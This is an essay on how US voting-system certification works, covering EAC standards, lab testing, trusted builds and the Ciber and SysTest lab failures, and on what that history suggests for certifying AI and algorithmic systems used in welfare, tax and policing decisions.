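# What election technology certification teaches about certifying AI for public decisions

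## How voting systems are approved, and what counts as a public decision by AI

Voting system certification is the formal approval of the machines and software that record and count votes, after tests against a written standard. It is one way for a government to establish that software deciding something important deserves trust, when hardly anyone who depends on the software can inspect it. American election officials have worked on this problem for more than thirty years. Welfare offices, tax authorities and courts now face the same problem when they buy software, some of it AI, that decides or helps decide who gets a benefit or who is suspected of fraud, but they have no approval programme of comparable age.

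Election officials use "certification" for two different acts, which causes confusion. One is the approval of a voting system before anyone votes on it. The other happens after the count, when a county board or a state's chief election official signs off the totals. Calling the later act "declaring the result official" is clearer and reserves "certification" for the approval of systems. A voting machine's certification is not evidence that a particular count on that machine was right.

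### The machines

Most American voters mark a paper ballot, and an optical scanner counts it, either in the polling place or at a central office. Ninety per cent of the jurisdictions that answered a 2022 federal survey used scanners, according to the *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025) by the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal body that certifies voting systems.

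On a paperless voting machine, the voter touches a choice on a screen and the machine records it only in its own memory. If the software records the wrong choice, no ballot or other record outside the machine shows what the voter wanted. Paperless machines are a type of direct-recording electronic machine, a category that also includes some machines that print a paper trail. Direct-recording machines as a whole have become much less common over the past twenty years.

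A ballot-marking device prints the voter's choices on paper, and a scanner then counts the paper. Officials long kept these devices mainly for voters with disabilities. In 2020 Georgia, South Carolina and several large counties began to use them for everyone who votes in person on election day, and the share of voters living in such places rose from 1.6 to 17.7 per cent, according to figures in the EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems*.

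Officials use office software called an election management system to lay out the ballots before an election and add up the totals afterwards. Certification covers the machines, this software and the manuals together, because a scanner that reads every mark perfectly can still report the wrong winner if the file describing the ballot swaps two candidates.

### From volunteers to a federal programme

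The idea of national standards goes back to 1975, when the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, reported that states and counties lacked the technical skill to write standards and run tests themselves. The Federal Election Commission published the first standards in 1990, which states were free to ignore. *Independent Testing of Voting Systems*, an account from inside the laboratory trade, describes the mundane problems that led to them. Vendors went out of business and left counties with machines nobody would support. Some machines broke after a few elections, and warehouse conditions in Phoenix and in Hilo, Hawaii, damaged others.

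The 1990 standards called for independent tests but did not settle who would run them. In 1992 the National Association of State Election Directors volunteered to accredit laboratories, using unpaid auditors. It accredited its first hardware laboratory in 1994 but did not accredit one for software until 1996. More than 40 states eventually required laboratory approval before approving a system themselves. The people who revised the standards for 2002 were pleased with the results, writing that failures were declining and now mostly involved old equipment, untested configurations or bad management.

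Congress took a different view after the 2000 presidential election, and the Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the EAC to adopt standards, accredit laboratories and certify systems. The law also ordered the replacement of punch-card and lever machines, and about $3.65 billion in federal money followed. The EAC adopted its first standard, the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), in 2005, and its full programme took effect in January 2007, according to its *Certified Voting Systems* page (2026). It issued its first certificate in February 2009, to a MicroVote system, after an evaluation that Route Fifty's *EAC certifies first voting system under voluntary guidelines testing program* (2009) put at 17 months.

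Counties spent much of the $3.65 billion on new machines in the years right after 2002, so those machines had at best passed through the old volunteer programme. Agencies buy when they have a budget and a deadline, whether or not the standard is ready, and buyers of AI will probably do the same.

### One system through federal approval

Verity Vanguard 1.1 is a voting system made by Hart InterCivic of Austin, Texas. It revises version 1.0, which in July 2025 became the first system certified to the current standard, VVSG 2.0. Hart applied for certification of version 1.1 on 7 August 2025, and the EAC accepted the application on 20 November and certified the system on 26 June 2026 (EAC, *Verity Vanguard 1.1*, 2026).

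The EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* sets the rules for what happens between those dates. In the application, the manufacturer lists every device in the system with its version and limits, and names the edition of the VVSG to test against and the laboratory that will do the testing. Hart chose SLI Compliance, a private company in Wheat Ridge, Colorado (EAC, *Hart Verity Vanguard 1.1 Application Approval Letter*, 2025). Manufacturers choose and pay their own testers, which has caused problems. EAC staff have five business days to accept a package or return it for completion. Hart waited fifteen weeks for acceptance, possibly because the EAC returned its package.

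Before the main tests begin, the laboratory checks that the system is ready for them. Its staff confirm that the documents and parts are there, read at least 1 per cent of the lines of code in each software package, and check whether a scanner can read a fully filled-in oval. The checks include a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system, working from a list of threats that the EAC has approved. The manufacturer must then attest that it has dealt with every critical weakness they found.

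The laboratory also writes a test plan, which the EAC must approve before it will review any test report based on that plan. Santos's *Hart InterCivic Verity Vanguard 1.0 EAC Certification Test Plan* (2024), which covers the earlier version of Hart's system, was revised twice in just over three weeks, both times to answer EAC comments. The laboratory runs the full set of tests on a new system. For a modified system, it tests the changes, then anything the changes might have affected, and then whether the parts still work together. SLI Compliance's *Certification Test Report* (2026) classifies version 1.1 as a modified system.

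SLI Compliance told the EAC that a system may face about 1,200 requirements, and since many of them apply to several components, a new test campaign can involve 6,000 to 8,000 individual tests. Testing Verity Vanguard reportedly took more than 6,000 hours of laboratory staff time. When a test fails, the laboratory logs the failure and the manufacturer must find the root cause and fix it. The whole system goes back to the manufacturer if it has a major fault, such as misreporting results, or if testing lasts 18 months without a report. If a requirement is ambiguous, the laboratory or the manufacturer can ask the EAC for a binding interpretation.

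After the last test, the laboratory sends its report to the EAC, whose staff review it along with the test plan and the individual test cases. The manual does not require them to repeat the tests, so the federal decision depends heavily on the laboratory's honesty and skill. EAC staff also attend a live demonstration of the system at the start and hear about each failure during testing.

Approving the test report does not certify the voting system. The EAC's *Hart Verity Vanguard 1.1 Test Report Approval Letter* (2026) lists three things Hart still had to document: a trusted build, the deposit of its software in an approved repository, and tools that let officials identify the certified version.

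The trusted build deals with a gap that is easy to overlook. Programmers write source code, which people can read. Computers run something else, the executable, a mass of machine instructions that another program (a compiler) produces from the source. Laboratory staff review the source, and voters use the executable. A manufacturer could, by mistake or on purpose, ship an executable that came from different source code, and the review would then be worthless. So the laboratory does the conversion itself. Its staff wipe a computer completely, install the compiler and other tools while the manufacturer may watch, load the source code they have reviewed, and produce the executable. They install that executable on the system before testing ends. (The EAC's *Road to Widespread Deployment* has the manufacturer supplying the build after the report. The manual's order is the safer one, because otherwise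 the laboratory might have tested one thing and approved another.)

At each stage the laboratory records a hash, a short string of fixed length computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always gives 256 bits, however long the file is. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the hash of the first. A county official can later compute the hash of the file on a machine in the county warehouse. If it matches the hash the laboratory recorded for the approved file, the official can take it that the two files are the same. The official's checking tool typically starts the machine from a separate disk, so that the check doesn't rely on the voting software being checked.

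A matching hash shows only that the software on a machine is identical to the approved version. If the approved version has a fault, every machine with a matching hash has it too.

In its certificate wording for version 1.1, the EAC (2026) limited approval to the "specific version and release of the product in its evaluated configuration" and disclaimed both endorsement and warranty. So the certificate does not cover a county's system if the county installs a newer version or connects the approved parts in a configuration the laboratory did not evaluate.

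### State approval, and the test before each election

Almost every state has its own procedure for approving voting systems, so a federal certificate alone does not clear a system for use there. One manufacturer told the EAC that "no state does it the same way". In Texas, independent examiners inspect the equipment, question the manufacturer and write reports, and the secretary of state holds public hearings before deciding. No secretary of state there has ever overruled the examiners. Maryland picks one system for the whole state. North Carolina makes manufacturers post a bond or letter of credit that can pay for a new election if defects in their system make one necessary. Unlike a laboratory report, this gives the manufacturer a direct stake in the outcome.

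Texas approved Verity Vanguard in April 2026, the sixth state to do so, according to a press release from Hart InterCivic (2026). Texas requires federal certification first, and version 1.1 did not have it until June, so the approval must have been for version 1.0. States generally treat a new version as a new submission, so Hart can expect to seek state approval again for version 1.1.

As a last check before each election, local officials run a stack of marked ballots with known totals through the machines and compare the results. They call this logic and accuracy testing. It is a small test compared with 6,000 hours in a laboratory, but it uses the election's actual ballot, with its candidates and their positions, which did not exist when the laboratory ran its tests.

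### A voluntary programme that most states rely on

No federal law obliges a state to use certified equipment. Any such obligation comes from state law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Election Systems* (2024) explains that many states have written some or all of the federal programme into their own statutes. The EAC overview gives inconsistent counts of these states. Its text says 41 states require some part of the programme, but its chart marks only 37 and the District of Columbia. The chart also lists Tennessee as having no such requirement, although the text quotes a Tennessee law that demands EAC certification for new precinct scanners. According to the chart, only eleven states and the District require federal certification itself, though it is sometimes said that most states do. The other states marked on the chart require only tests to the federal standard or tests by a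 federally accredited laboratory.

The distinction matters less in the market than on paper, because a standard can bind an industry without a national mandate if enough buyers insist on it. An official in a state that requires only laboratory tests to its own standards told the EAC that, practically speaking, a manufacturer could not come there without federal certification. VotingWorks won approval for its open-source voting machine in September 2026, when the EAC had no commissioners but its staff were still certifying systems. *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (Stella, 2026) reports the company's director, Ben Adida, as saying that VotingWorks could now offer its machine in nearly every state, up from very few before. Adida has an interest in selling the machine, but his claim fits what state officials report.

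### Public decision systems

A public decision system is software, AI or not, that makes or shapes a government decision about a person. A program that rejects a claim with no official involved makes the decision. A risk score that an official sees before deciding shapes it, and may settle it in practice if the official has little time for each file. Software that forecasts how many hospital beds a region will need is not covered, because it doesn't lead to a decision about any particular person.

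Suppose an unemployment benefits agency receives several thousand claims a week and buys a model that a contractor trained on the agency's past cases. For each claim, the model produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the claim is to be ineligible or false. If the score is above 0.9, the agency's software refuses the claim automatically. If the score is between 0.6 and 0.9, the software flags the claim for a fraud investigator and holds the payment in the meantime. The agency pays all other claims.

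This agency could adopt parts of the voting procedure fairly easily. It could demand a laboratory report before it buys a system, and it could record a hash of the file that holds the model's learned numbers, so that anyone could later check which version was used to refuse a given claim. But the two thresholds may well be stored outside that file. A manager could move the lower one from 0.6 to 0.5 in a minute, perhaps stopping the payments of hundreds more people, and the hash of the model would still match. Voting systems have a similar problem with the ballot file, which is why the county tests again before every election. The right answer is also much harder to establish for a claim than for a vote. People can usually see whom a voter chose by looking at a hand-marked ballot, but somebody has to use payslips, dates and the wording of the law to decide whether a claimant was eligible.

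Some of the best-known failures in this field involved no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in the second half of the 2010s, calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13, had a yearly income of A$26,000. The scheme treated this as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without earnings, and so calculated an overpayment that had never happened. In 2019 the government conceded that it could not lawfully raise a debt based on averaged income alone. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015, largely by comparing records automatically. The state later found that most of the accusations were wrong.

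These cases are still evidence about AI, because most of what went wrong had little to do with how the software reached its answer. An agency let a program act on people in bulk, nobody checked enough of its answers against the facts before the letters went out, and the burden of proof was on people who often no longer had their payslips. A learned model in the same position would do the same damage. The cases are weaker evidence about code review, because a clerk could have found the fault in the averaging rule by hand, but nobody can yet read the numbers inside a trained model that way.

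## What the standards require

A voting system's certificate covers only what the written standard includes. For most of the history of American certification, the standard's largest omission was security.

### The early standards

The 1990 and 2002 standards and VVSG 1.0 (2005) specified in detail what a machine had to do and what it had to withstand, such as heat, vibration and electrical disturbance. They also set numerical targets. The 2002 standards and VVSG 1.0 required a machine to run for an average of at least 163 hours between failures. A laboratory could test for that, but the target was lenient. If failures occur at random at that rate, about 9 per cent of machines break down during a 15-hour election day.

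The requirements mostly covered how machines perform when nobody is trying to cheat. A scanner that counted a test stack of ballots correctly could pass even if someone with brief access to it could replace its software. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist who has studied voting machines since 2004, makes this criticism in *New Voting Machine Purchases Should Be VVSG 2.0 Certified*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He excuses the 1990 and 2002 standards because computer security was then a young field, but not VVSG 1.1, which the EAC adopted in 2015 and which still did not require manufacturers to use modern security engineering.

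A stricter edition of a standard changes little while manufacturers can still certify to the old one. According to the EAC, no manufacturer ever submitted a system under VVSG 1.1 (Appel's post mentions machines that complied with 1.1, but none had a certificate to that edition). They kept certifying to the 2005 standard, which was still allowed. The EAC list as it stood after November 2025 has 88 certified systems, of which 81 met the 2005 standard, five the 2002 standard and two VVSG 2.0.

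The EAC eventually partly closed that route. Since 16 November 2023, new systems have had to meet VVSG 2.0, according to an issue paper by the manufacturer Clear Ballot (2025). Revisions of older systems apparently still qualify under the old rules, since the EAC certified Clear Ballot's ClearVote 2.5 to the 2005 standard two years later.

### What VVSG 2.0 changed

VVSG 2.0 is a rewrite that starts from 15 principles. *Election integrity requires free software* (Kooyman, 2026) quotes the ninth, that a voting system should be "auditable and enable evidence-based elections". Each principle has guidelines, and each guideline has numbered requirements narrow enough to test. One requirement covers machines whose totals are not at zero when the polls open. Another forbids side effects from pre-election testing, so that test votes cannot remain in the count. EAC's *Attachment A* (2025) is VotingWorks's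 declaration for its own system, with a "yes" beside each numbered item that the system supports. The laboratory also uses a separate document of test assertions, which break the requirements into checkable statements.

The most important new requirement is software independence, meaning that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. Paperless machines cannot meet this requirement. VVSG 2.0 also requires manufacturers to document what could go wrong with their system, including attacks, and to rate each threat. Other new requirements cover physical security, ballot secrecy, access for voters with disabilities, and data exchange between different manufacturers' equipment.

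Some requirements exclude a known bad design. In several older ballot-marking devices, the printed ballot travelled back past the printer after the voter had checked it, so hacked software could have added or changed votes. Requirement 9.1.5-G prohibits this paper path. A laboratory can verify compliance by looking at how the paper moves, without having to trust the software.

Systems certified to VVSG 2.0 took years to reach the market. The EAC adopted the standard in February 2021, accredited the first laboratory for it in December 2022 and received the first application in February 2023. Hart received its certificate on 7 July 2025, almost four and a half years after adoption. Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1 was certified on 26 November 2025, and VotingWorks (2026) announced its certificate on 28 September 2026.

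A new system needs thousands of individual tests, which explains some of the delay. SLI Compliance tested the VotingWorks system for 18 months, from December 2024 to June 2026, according to the *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (Bickley, 2026). The laboratory then revised its report twice to answer EAC comments before the agency approved it on 27 August. Less than three weeks after VotingWorks announced its certificate, the EAC had accepted an application for the next version. The EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026) lists eight systems in the queue in November, seven of them for VVSG 2.0. Three of those came from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), a large manufacturer that did not yet have a system certified to the new standard.

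Even after a new system is certified, counties can usually keep using equipment certified to earlier editions of the standard, as Votebeat (2025) explains, and tens of millions of voters live where the equipment is more than ten years old. Counties have historically replaced machines after about 9.7 years. The EAC expects them to replace more than half of the national stock between 2026 and 2032, though not necessarily with systems certified to VVSG 2.0. It estimates that replacing everything in 2028 would cost $2.71 billion. Some Americans will therefore probably vote in the 2030s on machines that met a standard from 2005. The EAC is already reviewing a draft VVSG 2.1, which it had not approved by October 2026, according to ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

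A benefits agency might replace its model every year, so an AI standard that described particular techniques would, on this timetable, be out of date before the first certificate was issued. Requirements about results last longer. Software independence, for example, applies equally to machines designed in 2021 and 2040 because it does not depend on how the machine works.

### Did a better standard produce a better machine?

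Appel had doubted that a law requiring manufacturers to make secure systems would work, because a laboratory that doesn't know how to judge security might still pass insecure ones. He changed his mind after Texas appointed him to examine Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0, the first system certified to VVSG 2.0.

Texas had six examiners, four chosen by the secretary of state and two by the attorney general, and each wrote a separate report. They met Hart's staff in Austin for three days in September 2025. *Examination Report on the Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System* (Appel, 2025) is based on Hart's documents, the laboratory's report, demonstrations and dozens of technical questions. Appel read his description of the security design to Hart's engineers sentence by sentence so that they could correct it. But the examiners did not have the time or resources to study the source code or open the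 machines, so he judged the design as Hart described it.

Appel called the system well designed and its security close to "state-of-the-art" for consumer-grade devices. The polling-place machines have no radio or network port. They check digital signatures on their software each time they start, and Hart wrote the applications in a language that prevents a common class of security flaw. On machine-marked ballots, the scanners read the printed names rather than a barcode, which voters could not have checked. The office software prevents election workers from loading the same batch of votes twice, as some have done by mistake with other systems. Appel wrote that on machines two generations older, installing vote-stealing software had been trivial even without physical access.

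He also found flaws, and some were serious:

- Every machine in a county signs its results with the same secret key. Someone who extracted the key from one machine could forge results files for every polling place in the county. Best practice is for each machine to generate its own key inside a security chip that never releases it.
- Hart's list of threats, which VVSG 2.0 requires, was incomplete in important ways.
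- If a voter writes in a candidate's name but forgets to fill in the oval, the scanner records no vote in that contest. Appel understood that Texas law would count it.
- One ballot-marking device drops provisional ballots, which officials count only if the voter later proves eligibility, into the same box as all the others. The link between ballot and voter is then lost, unless a poll worker opens the box and takes the top ballot out straight away, at some cost to secrecy.
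- The central scanner cannot count hand-marked and machine-printed ballots in one batch. It rejects whichever kind it was not set for, and staff have to find those sheets in the pile and scan them again.

SLI Compliance had passed the system with its shared key, and the EAC had certified it. Either the standard allows that design or the laboratory did not see it as a breach. The trouble with write-ins and provisional ballots has a different cause, since a national standard cannot cover every state's law. Benefits rules also vary by place, so an AI system that follows a national standard could still misapply local rules.

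Appel's evidence that the standard made the difference is only suggestive. He examined one system, and its maker, the first company to complete the new process, may have been unusually good at security. Engineers also learned a lot between 2005 and 2025, so some of the improvement would have happened under any standard. It would be fairer to compare Verity Vanguard with a system certified to the old standard in the same year, such as ClearVote 2.5. The case for individual requirements is stronger. Several older devices had the dangerous paper path, the new standard prohibits it, and the new device doesn't have it.

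Appel thought a sophisticated attacker might still be able to hack the machine without inside help, and he recommended checks on paper ballots however good the software was.

### Current rules for AI in public decisions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a certification law. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether someone gets, keeps or must repay a benefit, and some that police use to assess people. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that providers must also monitor the system in use and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

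For benefits, policing and the courts, providers carry out this assessment themselves. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do assessments. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them because the standards were late, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. The 2026 amendments enacted a postponement.

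The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum. It also may not cover some of the failures described earlier. Its definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. According to the Act's recitals, the administrative work of tax authorities does not count as law enforcement, so a tax fraud score may fall outside the high-risk list too.

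ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is sometimes mentioned as a certificate for AI. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and effects on people, what records they keep and how they correct problems. An auditor checks that these procedures exist and that staff follow them. A company could hold the certificate even if one in five people its model flags for fraud is innocent, as long as it had assessed that risk and handled it according to its own policy. An equivalent certificate for Hart would cover how it manages its factory, but would not require a test of the scanner.

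US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classifies AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it, keep it under human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. They are supposed to stop using systems that fall short, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. Each agency judges its own compliance, and the memorandum sets no pass mark for the tests. It also does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance, so it would not have applied to Michigan's MiDAS.

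Canadian federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that Cen and Alur counted in 2024 at 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels. Duties are stricter at higher levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the system's risk score is reduced by 15 per cent. A system with a raw score of 58 per cent would then drop from level three to level two, where it may decide without a person. Departments can therefore avoid the requirement for a human decision by giving good answers about their other safeguards, and no outsider has to test whether those safeguards work.

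### Tests that comply and prove little

American crime laboratories already work under a standard for one kind of software that affects people's liberty, probabilistic genotyping software, which interprets DNA samples containing material from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in cases, and the standard ASB 018, published in 2020, covers those tests. One federal court counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the results.

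Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, searched five published test reports, totaling more than 280 pages, for passages that could satisfy each of the standard's requirements. They read the requirements as generously as the wording allowed. All five reports complied on that reading but fell well short of what the standard's drafters evidently wanted.

The standards' wording explains much of this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" what happens if an analyst misjudges how many people contributed to a sample. The analyst has to estimate that number and enter it, and the estimate strongly affects the result. In New York City's 2021 tests, users guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software's results then wrongly suggested that some true contributors had not contributed. Laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland also complied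 with the standards, although they tested the software's error rates using the correct number, which an analyst in a real case does not have.

The standard has no pass mark either, and it does not require laboratories to set their own in advance. Maryland found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software performed "as expected", although nobody had written down beforehand what rate would be too high. The standard also does not set the number of samples. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures, while New York used 40. None of the laboratories used the failures they saw to rule out particular kinds of sample, although setting such limits was a main purpose of the tests.

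The study examined only five reports, all on one product, STRmix, while roughly a hundred American laboratories may have such reports. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases that involve this software. An accreditation body might also read the requirements more strictly than they did. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the five are older than the standard. But the age of those three makes the finding worse for the standard, because laboratories could satisfy it without changing what they were already doing.

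The AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy has the same weakness as requirements to "address" or "consider" something. Unless the harmonised standards set numerical accuracy levels, or at least require providers to set them before testing, a provider can measure its system's accuracy and declare any result appropriate.

### Requirements a laboratory could test

Many of the rules an AI standard needs are as simple as a check for non-zero totals. For the benefits agency with the claim-scoring model, a standard could require the software to store the model version and both thresholds with every decision. It could forbid the software from treating a missing document as evidence of fraud, and require it to send any claim unlike those in the tests to a member of staff. It could also require that income for each fortnight be based on evidence about that fortnight. Robodebt would have failed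 this last requirement, which a tester could check in an afternoon with a dozen invented claims.

Limits on error rates need more careful wording. A usable requirement might be that the system refuses no more than 1 in 500 of the claims that qualified staff find valid without seeing the score, measured on a random sample of the agency's claims from the past year. This specifies which error counts, who decides the right answer, which cases the tester uses and what error rate fails. If an official sees the score before deciding, the test would have to include officials, because the genotyping reports show how much a user can change the result.

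Someone must also decide what happens when the evidence is thin. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence passes a threshold. The threshold determines how often good systems fail and bad ones pass, while the presumption determines who has to produce the evidence. If the auditor presumes that a system complies, the vendor benefits from a small test, because a few cases can rarely prove otherwise. For public decision systems, the auditor should instead presume noncompliance and require the vendor to supply enough cases to show that the system complies, since the vendor and the agency hold the data and the claimants do not.

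However, no laboratory can derive the figure of 1 in 500. Suppose the test sample has 10,000 claims, 500 of them ineligible. If the system automatically refuses claims that score above 0.9, it stops 200 ineligible claims and wrongly refuses 20 valid ones. If the threshold is 0.8, it stops 300 and wrongly refuses 95. A tester can measure all four numbers exactly but can't tell from them whether stopping another 100 improper payments is worth leaving another 75 people without money they are owed. Vote counting seldom raises this problem, because a misread vote is equally bad whichever candidate loses it.

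Fairness between groups can be harder still, because treating groups equally by one measure can mean treating them unequally by another. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 claimants, with 100 ineligible claims in the first and 50 in the second, and a model flags 60 per cent of ineligible claims and 2 per cent of valid ones in both. In the first group it flags 60 ineligible claims and 18 valid ones, so 23 per cent of the people flagged have valid claims. In the second it flags 30 ineligible claims and 19 valid ones, so the share is 39 per cent. An agency could adjust the thresholds so that a flag was equally reliable in both groups, but then valid claimants in one group would be more likely to be flagged than those in the other. People who understand this arithmetic still disagree about which kind of equality matters more.

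A legislature should set these thresholds, or an agency should set them publicly before it buys a system, much as the EAC takes public comments on a draft standard. A laboratory can then test the system against them. If nobody sets a threshold, the agency will probably end up with the vendor's default.

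## Who chooses and pays the tester

A manufacturer that wants a voting system certified picks an accredited laboratory and pays it directly. People interviewed by the EAC suggested that testing a new system typically costs about $1 million. If Hart paid roughly that for the 6,000 hours that SLI Compliance reportedly spent on Verity Vanguard, the laboratory earned about $165 an hour.

Few other customers need this work. In 2026 only five manufacturers had VVSG 2.0 systems in testing or had applied to start, and a manufacturer comes back with each new version. A laboratory that fails a system over a doubtful requirement may lose a noticeable share of its future income, but it loses nothing by wrongly passing one unless somebody later discovers the fault. Even without a bribe, this can lead a tester to read an ambiguous requirement generously, or to accept the manufacturer's explanation of an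 odd result without looking further.

### The rules that are supposed to prevent this

The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) requires every laboratory to be accredited by a programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's assessors return after one year and then every two years. A laboratory may not test a system it helped to develop or accept a fee that depends on the result, and it normally may not work on the manufacturer's premises. Its testers may not own shares in the manufacturer or a direct competitor. Commission staff also approve the test plan and review the report.

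A manufacturer cannot switch laboratories during testing. If it abandons a test and applies again, the same laboratory must test the system, so the manufacturer can't take a failing system to a more lenient one. The EAC enforced the single-laboratory rule in 2007, when it halted the certification of a Sequoia system because the company had contracted with two laboratories, according to Route Fifty's *EAC halts certification of e-voting system* (2007).

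These rules deal with shares and bribes better than with repeat business. The manual defines a conflict of interest as a situation where the test outcome has a "direct and predictable effect" on the laboratory's finances. But it exempts testing contracts because it considers testing the laboratory's duty, not an outside interest. A manufacturer that finds one laboratory too strict can still take its next system to another.

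Other industries work the same way, but that is a weak defence of the practice. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists financial accounts, credit ratings, food safety and timber among the markets where the inspected company chooses and pays its inspector. But it also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

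### Ciber

Under the old volunteer programme, Wyle Laboratories tested voting machines and Ciber tested the office software. By 2006 Ciber was also reviewing the machines' source code, and the EFF, a digital rights organisation, called it the largest laboratory testing voting software.

The EAC took over accreditation in July 2006. NIST would not have a list of recommended laboratories until after the November election, so the EAC offered the existing laboratories interim accreditation and sent an assessor, Steven Freeman, to Wyle and Ciber in Huntsville, Alabama. Freeman (2006) reported in *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report* that a small branch office did Ciber's voting work, and that it had written quality procedures the year before but did not follow them. Ciber's reports described the tests too briefly, if at all, for a reader to tell whether staff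 had completed them. When Freeman compared Ciber's reports with Wyle's, he found tests that neither laboratory had run, because each expected the other to do them. Ciber also had no standard test methods, and its staff used tests developed by the manufacturer or wrote new ones for each product. The office's director blamed the parent company for not allowing staff time for quality management.

Wyle and a third laboratory, SysTest, received interim accreditation in August, but Ciber did not. *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* (Wilkey, 2007), a memo by the EAC's executive director, records that the EAC told Ciber in September to develop standardised tests and stop relying on test plans suggested by manufacturers. The EAC did not tell the public or local election officials. Burstein and Hall (2007) calculate in *Unlike Ballots, EAC Shouldn't Be Secretive* that nearly 70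 per cent of registered voters used equipment that Ciber had passed when they voted in November.

*Citing Problems, U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007) made the story public in the New York Times on 4 January 2007. According to InternetNews' *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab*, an EAC spokeswoman explained that the agency had not yet made a final decision on Ciber and would announce one when it did. But the EAC had already announced the two laboratories that passed. A county official who checked would have seen their names but had no way to learn that the EAC had found serious faults at the laboratory that tested the county's software.

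The EAC released Freeman's report on 26 January (beSpacific, *Election Assistance Commission Reports Document Flaws in Voting System Testing*). A few days later, Wilkey (2007) sent Ciber a list of outstanding faults, some of them basic. Ciber still had to develop a method for testing security. It had also admitted that it was unaware of many of the requirements because it had expected Wyle to cover them.

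In May Wyle announced that it had hired the director of Ciber's testing office and one of his colleagues. In June Wilkey recommended that the commissioners end the review. His memo contains no finding about the systems Ciber had already passed. Ciber applied again under the permanent programme and became the fifth accredited laboratory in October 2008, according to *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab*, an EAC press release published by Scoop.

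### SysTest

SysTest, which had passed the interim review, was among the first laboratories accredited under the permanent programme. In July 2008 the EAC wrote that SysTest was "allowing and inviting manufacturers to play an inappropriate role" in developing test plans, according to Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008).

That October, eight people from NIST and the EAC spent three days watching SysTest's staff work. NIST's *NVLAP Suspends Accreditation of SysTest Labs* (2008) describes testers who appeared to be running their tests for the first time. Three test methods failed because of faulty procedures, testers' mistakes or unfamiliarity with the set-up, and the visitors noticed problems that the testers had not reported. SysTest's policy was to validate its test methods while testing real voting equipment, so when something went wrong, nobody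 could be sure whether the machine or the test was at fault. Someone at SysTest had also given a client the impression that its equipment would pass.

NIST suspended the accreditation on 28 October, a week before the presidential election, but this did not affect machines already in use. SysTest Labs (2008) challenged the EAC's plan to suspend its accreditation too, first disputing the charge about assurances to clients. NIST restored the accreditation four months later, after SysTest had replaced some staff, trained others and documented its methods. NIST's *Reinstatement of Accreditation of SysTest Labs, Incorporated* (2009) notes that nobody had alleged a direct breach of ethics. SysTest later became SLI Compliance, the laboratory that tested Verity Vanguard.

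### Money, secrecy and supervision

Critics at the time blamed the fact that manufacturers paid the laboratories, and some of the findings are consistent with that. Ciber borrowed tests from manufacturers, who are unlikely to design tests that would expose their own mistakes, and SysTest reassured a client. But neither assessment found that a laboratory had knowingly passed a faulty system. Most of the findings concern staff who were untrained, short of time or unsure who was responsible for what, and those problems could continue no matter who paid.

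New York State offers a rough comparison because it hired laboratories itself, with mixed results. It signed a $3 million contract with Ciber in 2005, according to Computerwoche's *New York halts e-voting machine testing*, and Ciber's test plan drew criticism there too. But the state apparently got SysTest's better staff, because SysTest moved experienced testers to state certification work and left its federal testing to people who knew the equipment less well.

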